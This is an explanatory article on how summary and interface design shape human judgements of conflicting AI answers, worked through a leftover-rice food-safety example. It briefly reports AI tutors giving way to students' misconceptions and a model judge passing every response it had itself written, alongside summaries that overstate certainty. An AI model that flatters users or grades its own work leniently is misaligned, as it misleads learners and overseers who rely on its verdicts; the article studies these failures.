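# How interface and summary design affect human judgements of disagreements between AI models

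## Why people are asked to judge conflicting AI answers

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often give different answers to the same question. Many of these differences are only in wording. A *model disagreement* occurs when two or more AI outputs on the same question recommend different things or cannot all be right. Developers and researchers regularly ask a person to judge which output is right or better. This *rater* may be a paid crowd worker, an expert or an ordinary user.

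Raters rarely read everything the models wrote. They often see a *short choice*, a condensed question with a few answer options, which either replaces the full outputs or appears above them.

Suppose a user asks two AI models whether cooked rice left out overnight is safe to eat. Model A answers that thorough reheating makes it safe. Model B answers that reheating kills the bacteria but does not destroy a heat-stable toxin. The UK's Food Standards Agency warns in its *Safe Method* sheet on rice that bacteria can grow back from spores in rice left at room temperature and may produce toxins, which reheating will not remove. Model B is therefore right on the *decisive difference*, the point that determines which answer is better. Its answer omits the spores, but this does not make model A right. Chong (2022), in *Heat-stable Toxins from Bacillus cereus and Staphylococcus aureus*, an article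 for Hong Kong's Centre for Food Safety, explains that cooking kills the growing cells of *Bacillus cereus* while its spores survive normal cooking temperatures.

A rater who picks model B here has matched the *reference label*, the verdict that researchers treat as correct when they score raters. *Accuracy* is the share of raters' verdicts that match the reference label. *Rater agreement* is how often raters give the same verdict on the same item, often corrected for matches expected by chance. Raters can agree with one another and still be wrong. If nine in ten raters give the same wrong verdict on an item and the rest give the right one, most raters agree but accuracy is only 10%.

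Disagreement among raters is also separate from disagreement among models, though researchers use the same word for both. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied requests with no single right answer, such as "Write a metaphor about time". The models mostly gave similar answers. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the results fell into two visible groups, a large one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver. Yet when 25 people compared pairs of answers to requests from the same collection, they often disagreed, and on some pairs their votes were spread almost evenly across all the options.

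Raters can disagree for reasons unrelated to the models. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the causes into the data, the task and the raters, and counts interface design among the task factors. A confusing screen can therefore make raters disagree about outputs that do not conflict. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise, which comes from inattention, error or unclear guidelines, from signal, which comes from raters' own beliefs and experience. Disagreement over whether reheating destroys the toxin is noise, because at least one rater is wrong about a fact.

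### Facts, values and unstated assumptions

The rice answers conflict over a fact. Such conflicts have a correct verdict regardless of what the raters think, and a reference label can come from a safety authority, a worked proof or a check of whether a program runs. Accuracy therefore has a clear meaning, even though finding the correct verdict may take effort and the reference label may be wrong.

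Other conflicts remain even when everyone has the facts right. According to Food Standards Australia New Zealand's *Bacillus cereus in food*, most people who fall ill from these bacteria have mild symptoms and recover within a day or less, while young children, the elderly and people with weak immune systems can become seriously ill. Two models could agree on all of this and still give different advice, with one telling the user to throw the rice out and the other letting a healthy adult decide whether avoiding waste is worth the risk of a mild illness. More facts about the toxin would not settle this conflict because it is over values or preferences. Raters' judgements can show which advice people favour and how evenly they divide, but there is no independent label to score those judgements against.

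AI models differ in how often they ask for clarification when values conflict. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) tested six models on 100 items with such conflicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in full on all 100. Llama 3.3 70B complied in full on 57 and asked a clarifying question on 42, while Claude Opus 4.7 complied on 35 and asked on 60. To judge which behaviour is better, a rater would first need a view on when an assistant should stop and ask.

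The remaining source of conflict is an unstated assumption about the question. If the rice question were about rice left in the cooker overnight, one model might warn of toxins on the assumption that the cooker was off, while another might find no problem on the assumption that it was on its keep-warm setting. The second answer is reasonable if the rice stayed hot enough, since Chong advises holding cooked food above 60°C when people will not eat it at once. Each answer is right under its own assumption. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) defines an ambiguous question as one with several interpretations that may lead to different correct answers, and adds that a given model may reach only some of them. Two models can therefore give different valid answers and seem to contradict each other.

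A conflict like this has a correct verdict only once someone specifies how to interpret the prompt. Otherwise, each rater makes their own assumption, and the raters end up disagreeing too. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) manually analysed examples of rater disagreement from two preference datasets. One recurring cause was an underspecified prompt, where each response addressed a different valid interpretation. Others were matters of taste, such as length and format, and differing views on when a model should refuse.

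The standard for judging can be as unclear as the question. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three AI models checked 5,000 responses against OpenAI's model spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the responses as problematic and OpenAI's o3 flagged 35.5%. Agreement among the three models was 0.42 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Some of the disagreements were about what the rules meant, such as whether a response that deliberately gives only part of the information breaks a rule about being factual. A human judge does not help much in those cases until somebody decides what the rule requires.

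### What people do with the verdicts

The best-known use of these judgements is to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict the raters' choices. They then adjust the first model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) explains the intuition that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. He also warns that the "chosen" answer is often incorrect. It is only better than the alternative shown, and sometimes every answer is wrong. If raters find model A's reassurance about the rice more helpful than model B's warning, training will make the next model more likely to give the reassurance.

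People's verdicts are also used to compare models. On Arena, a public website that Lambert describes, users compare two models' responses and pick one or declare a tie. Much of this work has since moved to automatic judges, language models that grade other models' outputs. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the default way to evaluate open-ended model behaviour because they can grade at scale. It estimates that GPT-6, a strong judge, costs about $12 per 1,000 judgements. People apply subtler criteria, but nobody can hire enough of them to grade everything.

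People are increasingly left to settle the cases on which automatic judges disagree. Li and colleagues compared GPT-6 with JEV, a much cheaper judge that returns a verdict and probabilities but no reasoning. On one benchmark of difficult questions with objectively correct answers, the two disagreed on 69 items. Human adjudicators, working blind, sided with GPT-6 on 57 of them, with JEV on one, and with neither on the other 11. The researchers also used these verdicts to assess how far they could trust JEV. Their proposed system sends uncertain cases to the stronger model first, so people act more like auditors.

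Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, used people more directly. They tested whether AI tutors stick to a correction when a student presses them to agree with a misconception. Two models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged 4,529 responses and disagreed on 530. The two researchers settled these disagreements by discussion and found that the tutor had given way in 520, so the judge that reported a failure was almost always right. As a judge, GPT-5.2 flagged none of the responses it had written as a tutor, and it also missed most of Claude's failures. The labels rest on the judgement of the people who designed the benchmark, and a different panel might draw the line between tact and giving way elsewhere.

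Sending people only the conflicts leaves some failures undetected. In the same study, the researchers also checked a random sample of responses on which the judges agreed. They overturned 10 of the 98 usable cases, all of which both judges had passed. The sample is small, but at that rate the roughly 4,000 responses on which the judges agreed would contain about 400 further failures, compared with the 520 found through the conflicts. The likely reason is that models from different companies share some of their confident mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model both got an item wrong, they picked the same wrong option more often than chance would predict. The excess was statistically significant for two of three Claude models, and the comparison with the third had only 12 shared errors. Disagreement between models is therefore a good reason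 to ask a person to judge, but their agreement is only a weak reason to skip human review.

### From the outputs to a label

Several steps separate the models' outputs from the label that ends up in a dataset. A person or program summarizes the outputs, and a designer puts the summary on a screen. The rater answers in whatever form the screen allows, and the people running the study combine several raters' answers into one label. Information can be lost or added at each step.

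A summary of the rice answers might state that both models discuss thorough reheating and differ in how cautious they are. This is true, but it omits the decisive difference. The word "cautious" is also misleading, because it suggests a difference in temperament when one answer contains an error.

The screen can also add material, intentionally or not. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two people re-judged items on which two AI models and the existing dataset label did not all agree. They saw the old label and both models' stated reasons, which gave them more information but could also have swayed them. Subtler features of the screen matter too, but Lambert describes interface design for collecting preferences as more art than science, because few researchers have studied how small changes affect users.

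*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes four things that a rater's click on "A" may express: a real preference, a preference formed on the spot, a flaw in how the task measures preferences, or no preference at all, only an answer given because the task demands one. In the last case, recording the answer creates information that did not exist before. Recording can also destroy information. Lambert gives the example of an early Anthropic project in which raters marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, and the developers reduced it to "A" or "B" before training on it.

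The rule for combining answers can matter as much as any single answer. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, two adjudicators first judged alone and then discussed their differences. If they still disagreed, a majority of five votes decided the result: one for each adjudicator, one for each model and one for the original label. On a yes-or-no question, the two adjudicators' votes cancel out, so the votes of the models and the original label determine the "human-adjudicated" result.

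Model Council, a feature of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, brings the first part of this chain to ordinary office workers. It is part of Researcher, Copilot's tool for long research tasks, and only customers in an early-access programme can use it. According to Microsoft's support page, it runs the same question through a GPT model and a Claude model at the same time, keeps each model's full report, and adds a summary of where the two agree, where they differ and what each contributes that the other doesn't. The user can then choose one report or combine them.

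*Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), which announced the feature, adds that a separate judge model writes this summary, which Microsoft calls a cover letter. The letter covers the points on which the reports "meaningfully agree or diverge", including differences in magnitude, framing or interpretation. The judge model decides which differences are meaningful, so a letter could describe the disagreement between the rice answers as one of framing, and fit the announcement's description, without telling the reader about the toxin. Readers can find whatever the letter leaves out by opening the full reports, but a good letter gives them little reason to do so. The announcement includes benchmark results for a companion feature, Critique, in which a second model reviews and improves the first one's draft. It includes none for Council, so it doesn't show how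 often the cover letter identifies the difference that should decide the reader's choice.

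## Turning conflicting answers into a short choice

When one model turns two long reports into a short summary in a single step, as in Model Council, nobody can see where a difference was lost. A designer can make the work easier to check by dividing it into six steps: splitting each answer into single claims, matching the claims across answers, sorting the differences by type, picking the decisive difference, writing a neutral question with its options, and linking the question back to the source text. A language model can draft every step, but a person needs to check the result. Much of the evidence on how well models perform these steps comes from related fields, such as automated fact-checking.

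Suppose Model A answers the rice question, "Yes, as long as you reheat it until it is piping hot all the way through, which kills the bacteria. Next time, put it in the fridge soon after cooking and it will keep for three to four days." Model B answers, "Throw it out. Reheating kills the bacteria but does not destroy a toxin they may have left in the rice. Next time, chill it quickly and use it within 24 hours."

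### Splitting each answer into single claims

A claim here is a statement that carries one piece of information. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), an interface for comparing two AI responses, splits each response into sentences and uses GPT-4 to break each sentence into claims. For example, a clause about an actor who "has written and directed two short films" became one claim about writing and another about directing. The researchers told GPT-4 to use only words from the original, though it sometimes added or changed a few. *PaperTrail* (2026), which describes a tool for checking AI answers about scientific papers, adds that a reader should be able to verify a claim and understand it on its own.

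Model B's second sentence contains three claims: reheating kills the bacteria, the bacteria may have left a toxin in the rice, and reheating does not destroy that toxin. "Throw it out" has to become "Throw out cooked rice left out overnight", because someone who reads the sentence on its own can't tell what "it" refers to.

Language models are good at extracting claims from plain factual text. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 responses. One claim misstated the response, and 13 were accurate but made no sense without the surrounding text. The researchers found three claims that the model had missed. The responses were biographies and texts on science and geography, where most sentences state facts outright.

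Advice is harder to split because it often depends on conditions. If a model splits Model A's first sentence into "The rice is safe to eat" and "Reheating kills the bacteria", the first claim loses "as long as you reheat it" and misrepresents the answer. The original wording may also be ambiguous. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) introduces Claimify, an extraction method that flags text with several plausible readings when the context doesn't settle which is meant. If an answer mentioned rice "left in the cooker", a person would have to decide whether the cooker was on, or keep both readings.

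Repetition is another sign of a bad split. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) compared four splitting methods by hand. FActScore, an older method, covered the content about as completely as the best of the others but scored near zero on uniqueness because its claims repeated one another. A rater who sees the toxin mentioned in four slightly different claims may think Model B made four points.

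The person checking the split should therefore read the original beside the list and look for lost conditions, repeated claims and missing claims. Missing claims are the hardest to judge. In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), two annotators rated the quality of each extracted claim and counted the claims missing from each list. Their quality ratings correlated at 0.74, but their counts of missing claims correlated at only 0.58.

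### Matching claims that answer the same question

The next step is to match the claims in one answer to those in the other. Shi and colleagues convert each claim into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and link claims whose embeddings are similar. GPT-4 then supplies a keyword for each link.

Similar claims can answer different questions. "Reheating kills the bacteria" and "Reheating does not destroy the toxin" can both be true, because the toxin can outlast the bacteria that made it. But a matching program could link them under the keyword "reheating", and their nearly opposite verbs would then make them look contradictory to a rater.

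A safer method is to write down the question each claim answers and match only claims that answer the same question. *Beyond Natural Language* (2026) applies a strict version of this rule in Lara, a formal language for recording scientific claims. Lara treats two findings as contrary only when they concern the same systems, metric and experimental setting. In one test, two pairs of findings expressed the same disagreement in prose. Lara marked both findings in one pair as contested because they shared a setting. The findings in the other pair came from different settings, so Lara recorded no conflict and left an open question naming the measurement that would make them comparable.

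For the rice answers, the equivalent details are the food, how it was stored and the harm. A language model can draft a question for each claim and propose matches. A person should check every pair that might appear in the short choice, as well as the unmatched claims. If the model misses a match, a contradiction looks like two omissions, and the rater never learns that the answers conflict.

### Sorting the differences

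Once the claims are matched, each difference falls into one of four types. A *contradiction* is a pair of claims that cannot both be true of the same case. An *omission* is a relevant claim that only one answer contains. Answers differ in *emphasis* when both contain a claim but give it different weight, and in *assumption* when each claim holds under a different reading of the question. The rice answers sort as follows:

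| Question | Model A | Model B | Type of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the rice safe after thorough reheating? | Yes | No, throw it out | Contradiction |
| Does reheating kill the bacteria? | Yes | Yes | None |
| Can a toxin remain after reheating? | No mention | Yes | Omission |
| How long does promptly chilled rice keep? | Three to four days | 24 hours | Assumption |

If both models had mentioned the toxin, Model A in its last line and Model B in its first, they would have differed only in emphasis.

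The last row is the easiest to get wrong. The UK's Food Standards Agency tells food businesses to use chilled rice within 24 hours, while the US Mayo Clinic's *Food poisoning* page gives three to four days for leftovers in general. The two answers may rest on different assumptions about which authority's advice applies. If the user had asked about the rules for a British restaurant, the two claims would contradict each other.

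Language models tend to report too many contradictions. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) tested Gemini and GPT models on finding contradictions in companies' privacy policies. With a simple prompt, only 17.1% of the contradictions flagged by Gemini and 9.1% of those flagged by GPT were real. One false alarm involved WhatsApp's policy, which named WhatsApp Ireland as the provider for EU users in one sentence and gave WhatsApp LLC in the US as the contact for privacy questions in another. When the researchers added precise criteria for a contradiction, the figures rose to 25.0% for Gemini and 26.3% for GPT, but there were still about three false alarms for every real contradiction.

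It is easy to make the same mistake with the rice question. *Safe Handling of Cooked Rice* (Ingham, 2019) tells home cooks to refrigerate leftover rice within one hour, while Mayo Clinic allows two hours at room temperature. A cook who refrigerates the rice within one hour follows both. A person checking the labels can try to describe one situation in which both claims are true or both pieces of advice work. If that is easy, the difference is probably not a contradiction.

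A model's accuracy at sorting also depends on whose text it sorts. In *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (2025), model judges compared records of what the speakers in a dialogue believed with a reference record, and listed contradictions, omissions and other discrepancies. The researchers checked the results by hand for one dialogue. Claude Sonnet 4 was right about 72.5% of the discrepancies it reported in its own record, but 52.4% of those it reported in a person's record. A sorter that works on one model's answers therefore needs to be checked again before anyone uses it on another model's.

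Differing assumptions can instead make answers look as if they agree when they don't. *Illusion of Alignment* (2026) studied conversations in which people seemed to agree but meant different things. Differences over what a word meant made up only 24.2% of the cases in its test set and 18.1% of those in real meetings. Most of the others concerned which standard to apply, which cases a statement covered, what the speakers took for granted or how to carry something out. For example, two models could both call reheated rice "safe" when one means safe for a healthy adult and the other means safe for anyone. Comparing definitions would not reveal this, so the person checking should also ask what standard each answer uses and whom it covers.

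Some conflicts also come from the sources behind the answers. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) sorts conflicts between sources into changes over time, differences in scope or definition, different ways of measuring, and direct disagreement between reports. On average, the 32 models tested fully recalled 38.9% of measurement conflicts, but only about 18% of changes over time and of direct disagreements. A model that relies on memory to sort differences between answers may therefore mistake outdated advice for an error, so it helps to give the model the sources and their dates.

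### Picking the decisive difference

A short choice usually has room for one difference between the answers. To find the one that decides the verdict, a designer can reverse each difference in turn and check whether the verdict changes. If reheating destroyed the toxin, Model A would be right that last night's rice is safe, but that rice would be no safer if chilled rice kept for a week. The designer can therefore keep the disagreement about whether the toxin survives reheating and leave out the one about storage times.

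The table lists the disagreement over whether to eat the rice as a contradiction, but it lists the toxin, which explains that disagreement, as an omission. A model that picked only from the rows marked "contradiction" would miss the reason the answers conflict.

Programs often rank claims by relevance instead. DxHF has a model score each claim from 0 to 1 for relevance to the conversation, and shows low-scoring claims in lighter text. Relevance is a useful filter, but a relevant claim may not settle the disagreement. The user asked about rice left out overnight and did not mention toxins, so "Reheat it until it is piping hot" could score higher than the claim about toxins that settles the matter. A language model can run the reversal test and propose a deciding claim, but someone who knows the subject should confirm it, because the test only works if whoever runs it knows what follows from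 each claim.

That person should also check whether both answers leave out a decisive point. Suppose both models had told the user to smell the rice first. HealthyWA's *Safe cooling of cooked rice*, a Western Australian public health page, warns that contaminated rice does not look, taste or smell any different. Both answers would then contain the same dangerous mistake, and comparing them would not reveal it.

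The passage that decides between two answers can be very short. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined how models respond when users ask for study material or academic papers and mention a false statement along the way. The responses averaged 46.7 lines, of which only two or three contained phrases disputing or correcting the statement. In a test with 300 crowdworkers, English speakers who read responses that explicitly refuted the statement marked it as inaccurate in only 46.7% of ratings. The share fell to 28.7% when the response only hinted at the error. Length is only one possible reason that readers missed the correction, since the topics were technical and participants believed they were judging search suggestions. Even so, a summary that gives each part of an answer space in proportion to its length would probably drop the correction.

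Sometimes the models differ on two points, either of which could change the verdict. A single question with two options would combine these points, but a rater might agree with one model on the first and the other on the second. The designer can ask two questions or use a less condensed format.

### Writing the question and options

A poor short choice for the rice answers might look like this:

> Two AI models discuss reheating leftover rice. Model A gives practical advice, while Model B is more cautious. Which answer do you prefer?
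>
> - Model A (practical)
> - Model B (cautious)

The rater cannot tell that the rice sat out overnight or that the models disagree about its safety. The labels again hide the factual error, and the word "prefer" makes the choice seem a matter of taste. A rater who dislikes wasting food could reasonably pick Model A.

A better version would be:

> A user left cooked rice at room temperature overnight and asks whether it is safe to eat after thorough reheating. Which answer is correct?
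>
> - Yes. Reheating kills the bacteria, so the rice is safe. (Link to this passage in the full answer)
> - No. Reheating can leave a toxin behind, so the rice is unsafe. (Link to this passage in the full answer)

The words "at room temperature" rule out a cooker on its keep-warm setting. Each option gives one answer's conclusion and the reason that answer gave for it, and the options are about the same length. They omit the model names because a rater might trust one company more than another.

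The question "Does reheating destroy the toxin?" would be shorter still, but it would misrepresent Model A's answer, which never mentions a toxin. When the decisive difference is that one answer omits a point, a yes-or-no question about that point wrongly implies that this answer took a position on it.

A language model can draft the wording and check that the options match in length and form. To check neutrality, a designer can show the draft to a few people who have not read the answers and ask which option the writer favours. If most of them name the same option, the wording probably favours it. Some disputes need more than two options.

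### Keeping a link to the source text

Readers should be able to trace every claim in the short choice back to the passage it came from. This is easiest if the program saves the passage when it first splits the answer into claims. PaperTrail, for example, prompts the model to copy the exact text that expresses each claim, along with any text that supports it.

*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a design that includes such links for lawyers choosing between two AI summaries of the same deposition, the written record of a witness's testimony under oath. The nine transcripts in the dataset average about 3,760 lines. A model first extracts facts from the transcript and records the page and line numbers for each. A model then checks each summary against this list and rates every fact as fully present, partly present or missing.

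The lawyer sees the two summaries side by side. Facts in both appear in green, facts only in the first in blue, and facts only in the second in yellow. A separate list shows the facts missing from both. Clicking a fact's citation opens the passage in the transcript.

Farzi and colleagues built a working prototype but describe the design as a vision. They report no tests with lawyers or anyone else, so their work doesn't show whether it leads to better or faster choices. The colours show only whether a fact is present, so a minor detail gets the same highlight as a crucial admission. In their example, one summary was prompted for brevity and the other for completeness. The longer one will usually contain more unique facts, and a hurried reader could mistake more colour for better quality.

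Listing the facts missing from both summaries requires a transcript to check against. For the rice answers, a designer would need to supply guidance from an authority instead. The list would then show that both answers omit the spores.

A link can also lead to the right passage when that passage supports only part of the claim. Farzi and colleagues give the example of a summary that mentions a $10 million life insurance policy. The transcript supports the amount but not the type of policy, so the prototype marks the citation as insufficient. The person checking a short choice should open each link and compare every part of the claim with the passage.

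*Pushback in a Haystack* kept the source in view differently. The researchers needed people to label phrases in which a model disputed or affirmed a user's statement, but labelling whole responses would have taken too long. Each annotator saw one target line in normal text, with the rest of the response greyed out but still readable. They picked a category and highlighted the words that fitted it. Ten native speakers labelled 1,000 lines in five languages, with two people labelling each line. For the rice answers, the sentence about the toxin would be in black and the rest of Model B's answer in grey, so the rater could find the important line at once and still see whether the surrounding text changed its meaning.

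Agreement within each pair was high (kappa 0.80 to 0.89). Greying may not be the reason, because the researchers did not compare it with any other display. In the four languages other than English, annotators also started from the lead annotator's labels for an English translation, which probably raised their agreement. The annotators' task was to identify kinds of phrases, which is easier than judging which of two answers is right.

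The scheme also depends on who or what selects the line. Gemini 3.5 Flash first picked out candidate passages, since random sampling would have produced mostly lines with nothing to label. The researchers removed its labels before annotators saw the lines. In a short choice, however, the highlighting shows the rater which line is supposed to matter. If a model highlights the storage advice, the sentence about the toxin stays grey.

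### How far to condense

Designers can condense conflicting answers to any of five degrees. The pairings below of formats with the disputes they suit are a judgement based on how each format works, and no experiment has established them.

| Format | What the rater sees of the rice answers | Kind of dispute it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Full texts with highlights | Both answers, with the toxin sentence marked | Tone, structure or reasoning across a whole answer; important omissions |
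| Aligned claim lists | Every claim, with matching claims linked | Long factual answers with many possible errors |
| Contrast table | One row for each question on which the answers differ | Several differences that the rater must weigh together |
| One-paragraph summary | A short account of why the models disagree about reheating | Differing assumptions that need explaining |
| One question, two options | Whether thorough reheating makes the rice safe | One contradiction, with the assumptions settled |

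Full texts are best when an answer's quality depends on how its parts fit together. Shi and colleagues note that their claim lists are unsuited to judging a text's overall coherence, tone or style. For example, a kind answer and a rude one that make the same claims could have identical lists.

*LLMartini* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a separate project from DxHF, falls between these formats. It divides several models' answers into matching segments, merges the content they share and colours the differences. In a study with 18 people, users finished faster, with less mental effort and greater satisfaction, than when they compared and combined answers by hand. These results show that the format is convenient, but not whether people caught factual errors. Merging removes the repetition that makes long answers tiring to compare, but it risks hiding small differences in wording. For example,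 it could easily combine "reheating kills the bacteria" and "reheating kills the bacteria but not the spores" into one sentence.

A contrast table works well for disputes over values, because the designer can use it to set out the advantages and drawbacks of each answer without favouring either. If two models agreed on the risk from the rice but gave different advice, the rows could cover the likely illness, the people most at risk and the food wasted. With a single question, the designer would have to choose which of these to mention.

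A paragraph has room to explain that one model assumed the cooker was off and the other assumed it was keeping the rice hot. It also gives its writer the most freedom to favour one side, since a phrase such as "Model B merely adds" can do so without stating anything false. Whoever checks the paragraph should compare each sentence with the claim lists.

The single question is the fastest to read and depends on every earlier step. It suits the rice answers because they depend on one fact and the question can state how the rice was stored. If the designer does not know how the user stored the rice, it is better to ask the user before asking a rater.

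Truncating answers without analysing them is riskier than any of these formats. An early LLMartini prototype showed each model's answer on an expandable card that displayed only the first 50 characters. *Pushback in a Haystack* found that responses mixing agreement and correction usually put the agreement first, so a card like that would often show the agreement and cut off the correction.

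## What a short choice keeps and what it loses

Every format except the full texts leaves something out. A basic result in information theory, the *data-processing inequality*, limits how good the remainder can be. Let *V* be the correct verdict between two answers, *O* the models' full outputs and *S* the short choice. The mutual information *I(V; O)* measures, in bits, how much knowing *O* reduces uncertainty about *V* on average. If the summariser (a person or a program) sees only the outputs, *S* can depend on *V* only through *O*, and then:

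*I(V; S) ≤ I(V; O)*

The short choice cannot contain more information about the correct verdict than the outputs do. If neither rice answer had mentioned a toxin, no rewording of them could have revealed it. The two sides of the inequality are equal only when a reader of the short choice would learn nothing more about the verdict from the full outputs.

The limit assumes that the summariser adds nothing, but a language model has knowledge from its training and may also run a search. If it looks up official guidance on rice and adds that reheating will not remove the toxin, the short choice may contain more information than the two answers did. The limit is then the information in the answers and the added material together. The added material can be wrong, so the rater should be able to see that it came from neither answer.

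A rater may also know things that neither answer contains. A food scientist, for example, could choose correctly between the bare options "safe" and "unsafe" from her own knowledge alone. But she would have the same knowledge when reading the full outputs, so a perfect reader would still do at least as well with the full text.

### When less text improves accuracy

The inequality concerns the information in a text, but raters miss much of what they read. The crowdworkers in *Pushback in a Haystack*, for example, often missed even an explicit refutation. If a short choice contained the refutation and little else, they wouldn't have to search for it.

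Condensing a text does not always reduce accuracy when the reader is a model. *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues, 2025) tested how well two models judged whether documents were relevant to a search query. The models saw either the full document or a summary of about 80 or 120 tokens (words or parts of words). On one collection, GPT-4o's agreement with human assessors, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.524 with the shorter summaries and 0.517 with full documents. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was less stable, and on another collection its agreement fell from 0.381 with full documents to 0.101 with the shorter summaries. Relevance is also easy to preserve, because a summary nearly always keeps a document's topic, though it may drop the one sentence that decides between two answers.

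In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) summarised reports from large US companies for a commercial product that forecasts share returns. Two models each wrote a summary, and an AI agent checked their differences against the source and chose the better-supported one. The correlation between predicted and actual returns was 8.3% higher with the resulting summaries than with the full reports. Ordinary summaries, which one model wrote in a single pass, led to worse forecasts than the full reports did.

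### The break-even point

Whether condensing helps raters depends on how often the decisive difference survives. This share is the *retention*, *r*. Let *a1* be raters' accuracy on short choices that keep the decisive difference, *a0* their accuracy on those that lose it, and *aF* their accuracy on the same items with the full text. Their average accuracy with the short choice is:

*r × a1 + (1 − r) × a0*

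Condensing pays when this is greater than *aF*. If *a1* is greater than *a0*, solving for *r* gives:

*r > (aF − a0) / (a1 − a0)*

In an invented example, raters are right 75% of the time when the short version keeps the decisive difference, 45% when it omits it, and 62% with the full text. The short version then gives better accuracy than the full text only if it keeps the difference in more than (0.62 − 0.45) / (0.75 − 0.45) = 0.17 / 0.30, or about 57%, of cases. If it kept the difference in 80% of cases, average accuracy would be 69%, seven points higher than with the full text. At 50%, accuracy would be 60%, two points lower.

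The 45% is below the 50% expected from guessing because a summary that loses the main point can also steer raters towards the wrong answer. If such summaries misled raters more and *a0* fell to 30%, the threshold would rise to about 71%. The threshold also rises with the raters' skill. For experts who get 72% right from the full text, with the other two figures unchanged, retention would have to exceed 90%. Condensing is therefore more likely to help hurried raters than careful specialists.

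If *a1* is no higher than *aF*, the short choice cannot be more accurate at any level of retention. It might still be worth using, because the formula doesn't account for time. A team that can collect three quick verdicts in the time one slow verdict takes may accept a small loss of accuracy on each.

### What drops out

Conditions and hedges are among the easiest things to lose, as when "Probably safe if it was out for less than an hour" becomes "safe". In *Possible or Definite?* (2026), Du, Lu and Qu measured this loss in medical records. They collected 1,200 documents and marked 9,184 phrases, such as "possible" or "cannot exclude", that showed how certain the writer was about a finding. Three models then summarised each document for another clinician or rewrote it for patients.

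The models often dropped the finding. When they kept it, they preserved its level of certainty in only 34% to 46% of cases, depending on the model and the task. In another 38% to 45%, they stated the hedged finding as definite. These figures are uncertain because a program marked the phrases, and two reviewers found only 82% of a sample correct. But the models rarely added doubt, so their errors clearly leaned towards overstating certainty.

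Summaries can also leave out the limits on a claim. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. In one trial, two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, without mentioning the doses or the 26-week period.

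Broad conclusions of this kind appeared in 20 of 100 medical abstracts, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them, 89 of Llama 3.3's and 31 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. No Claude model's rate differed significantly from that of the original abstracts. For full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by medical experts. The definition of "broad" counts even a change from "was associated" to "is associated", which would hardly mislead a rater.

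These models are no longer current, but the cause may persist. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that models rated scientific conclusions and sweeping general statements more highly than laypeople and experts did. ChatGPT-5 also preferred general statements for reporting science, while the human respondents disfavoured them.

Asking for accuracy does not reliably fix this. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion roughly doubled. Du and colleagues told models to preserve hedged statements and rely only on the source. In every test, this raised the share of certainty levels that the summaries preserved, but the best result was only about 63%. Naming what the summary must keep probably works better than asking for accuracy, but the two studies used different models and texts, so the comparison is loose.

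A short choice can also lose the support for an answer, starting with the *reasons*. If the options shrink to "safe" and "unsafe", raters have to rely on what they already believe about rice. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o as a judge and replaced arguments of up to 100 words with one-word answers such as "yes" and "no". GPT-4o gave both sides very low scores because it had almost nothing to assess.

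A short choice can keep a model's reason but lose the *evidence* behind it. Suppose Model B cited a food safety agency and Model A cited nobody. A short choice with one sentence of reasoning for each would make them look equally well founded. Polished prose makes such gaps harder to notice. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), both human raters and model judges found current models' summaries well written but less informative than human ones.

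*Tone* and *coherence* can change as well. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examined summaries of Japanese YouTube videos. Condensing mainly removed conversational hedges, which made formal ones relatively more prominent. A speaker who sounded hesitant in the video could seem more measured in the summary. Similarly, if Model A called the rice safe in its first line and said to throw it out in its last, a short choice that quoted only the first line would hide the contradiction.

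A summary can leave out a third answer when its designer wants only two options. Suppose Model C replies, "Was the cooker on its keep-warm setting?" That may be the best response, but it fits neither "safe" nor "unsafe". Even if the summary includes all three answers, people can't choose Model C's if the answer format offers only those two options.

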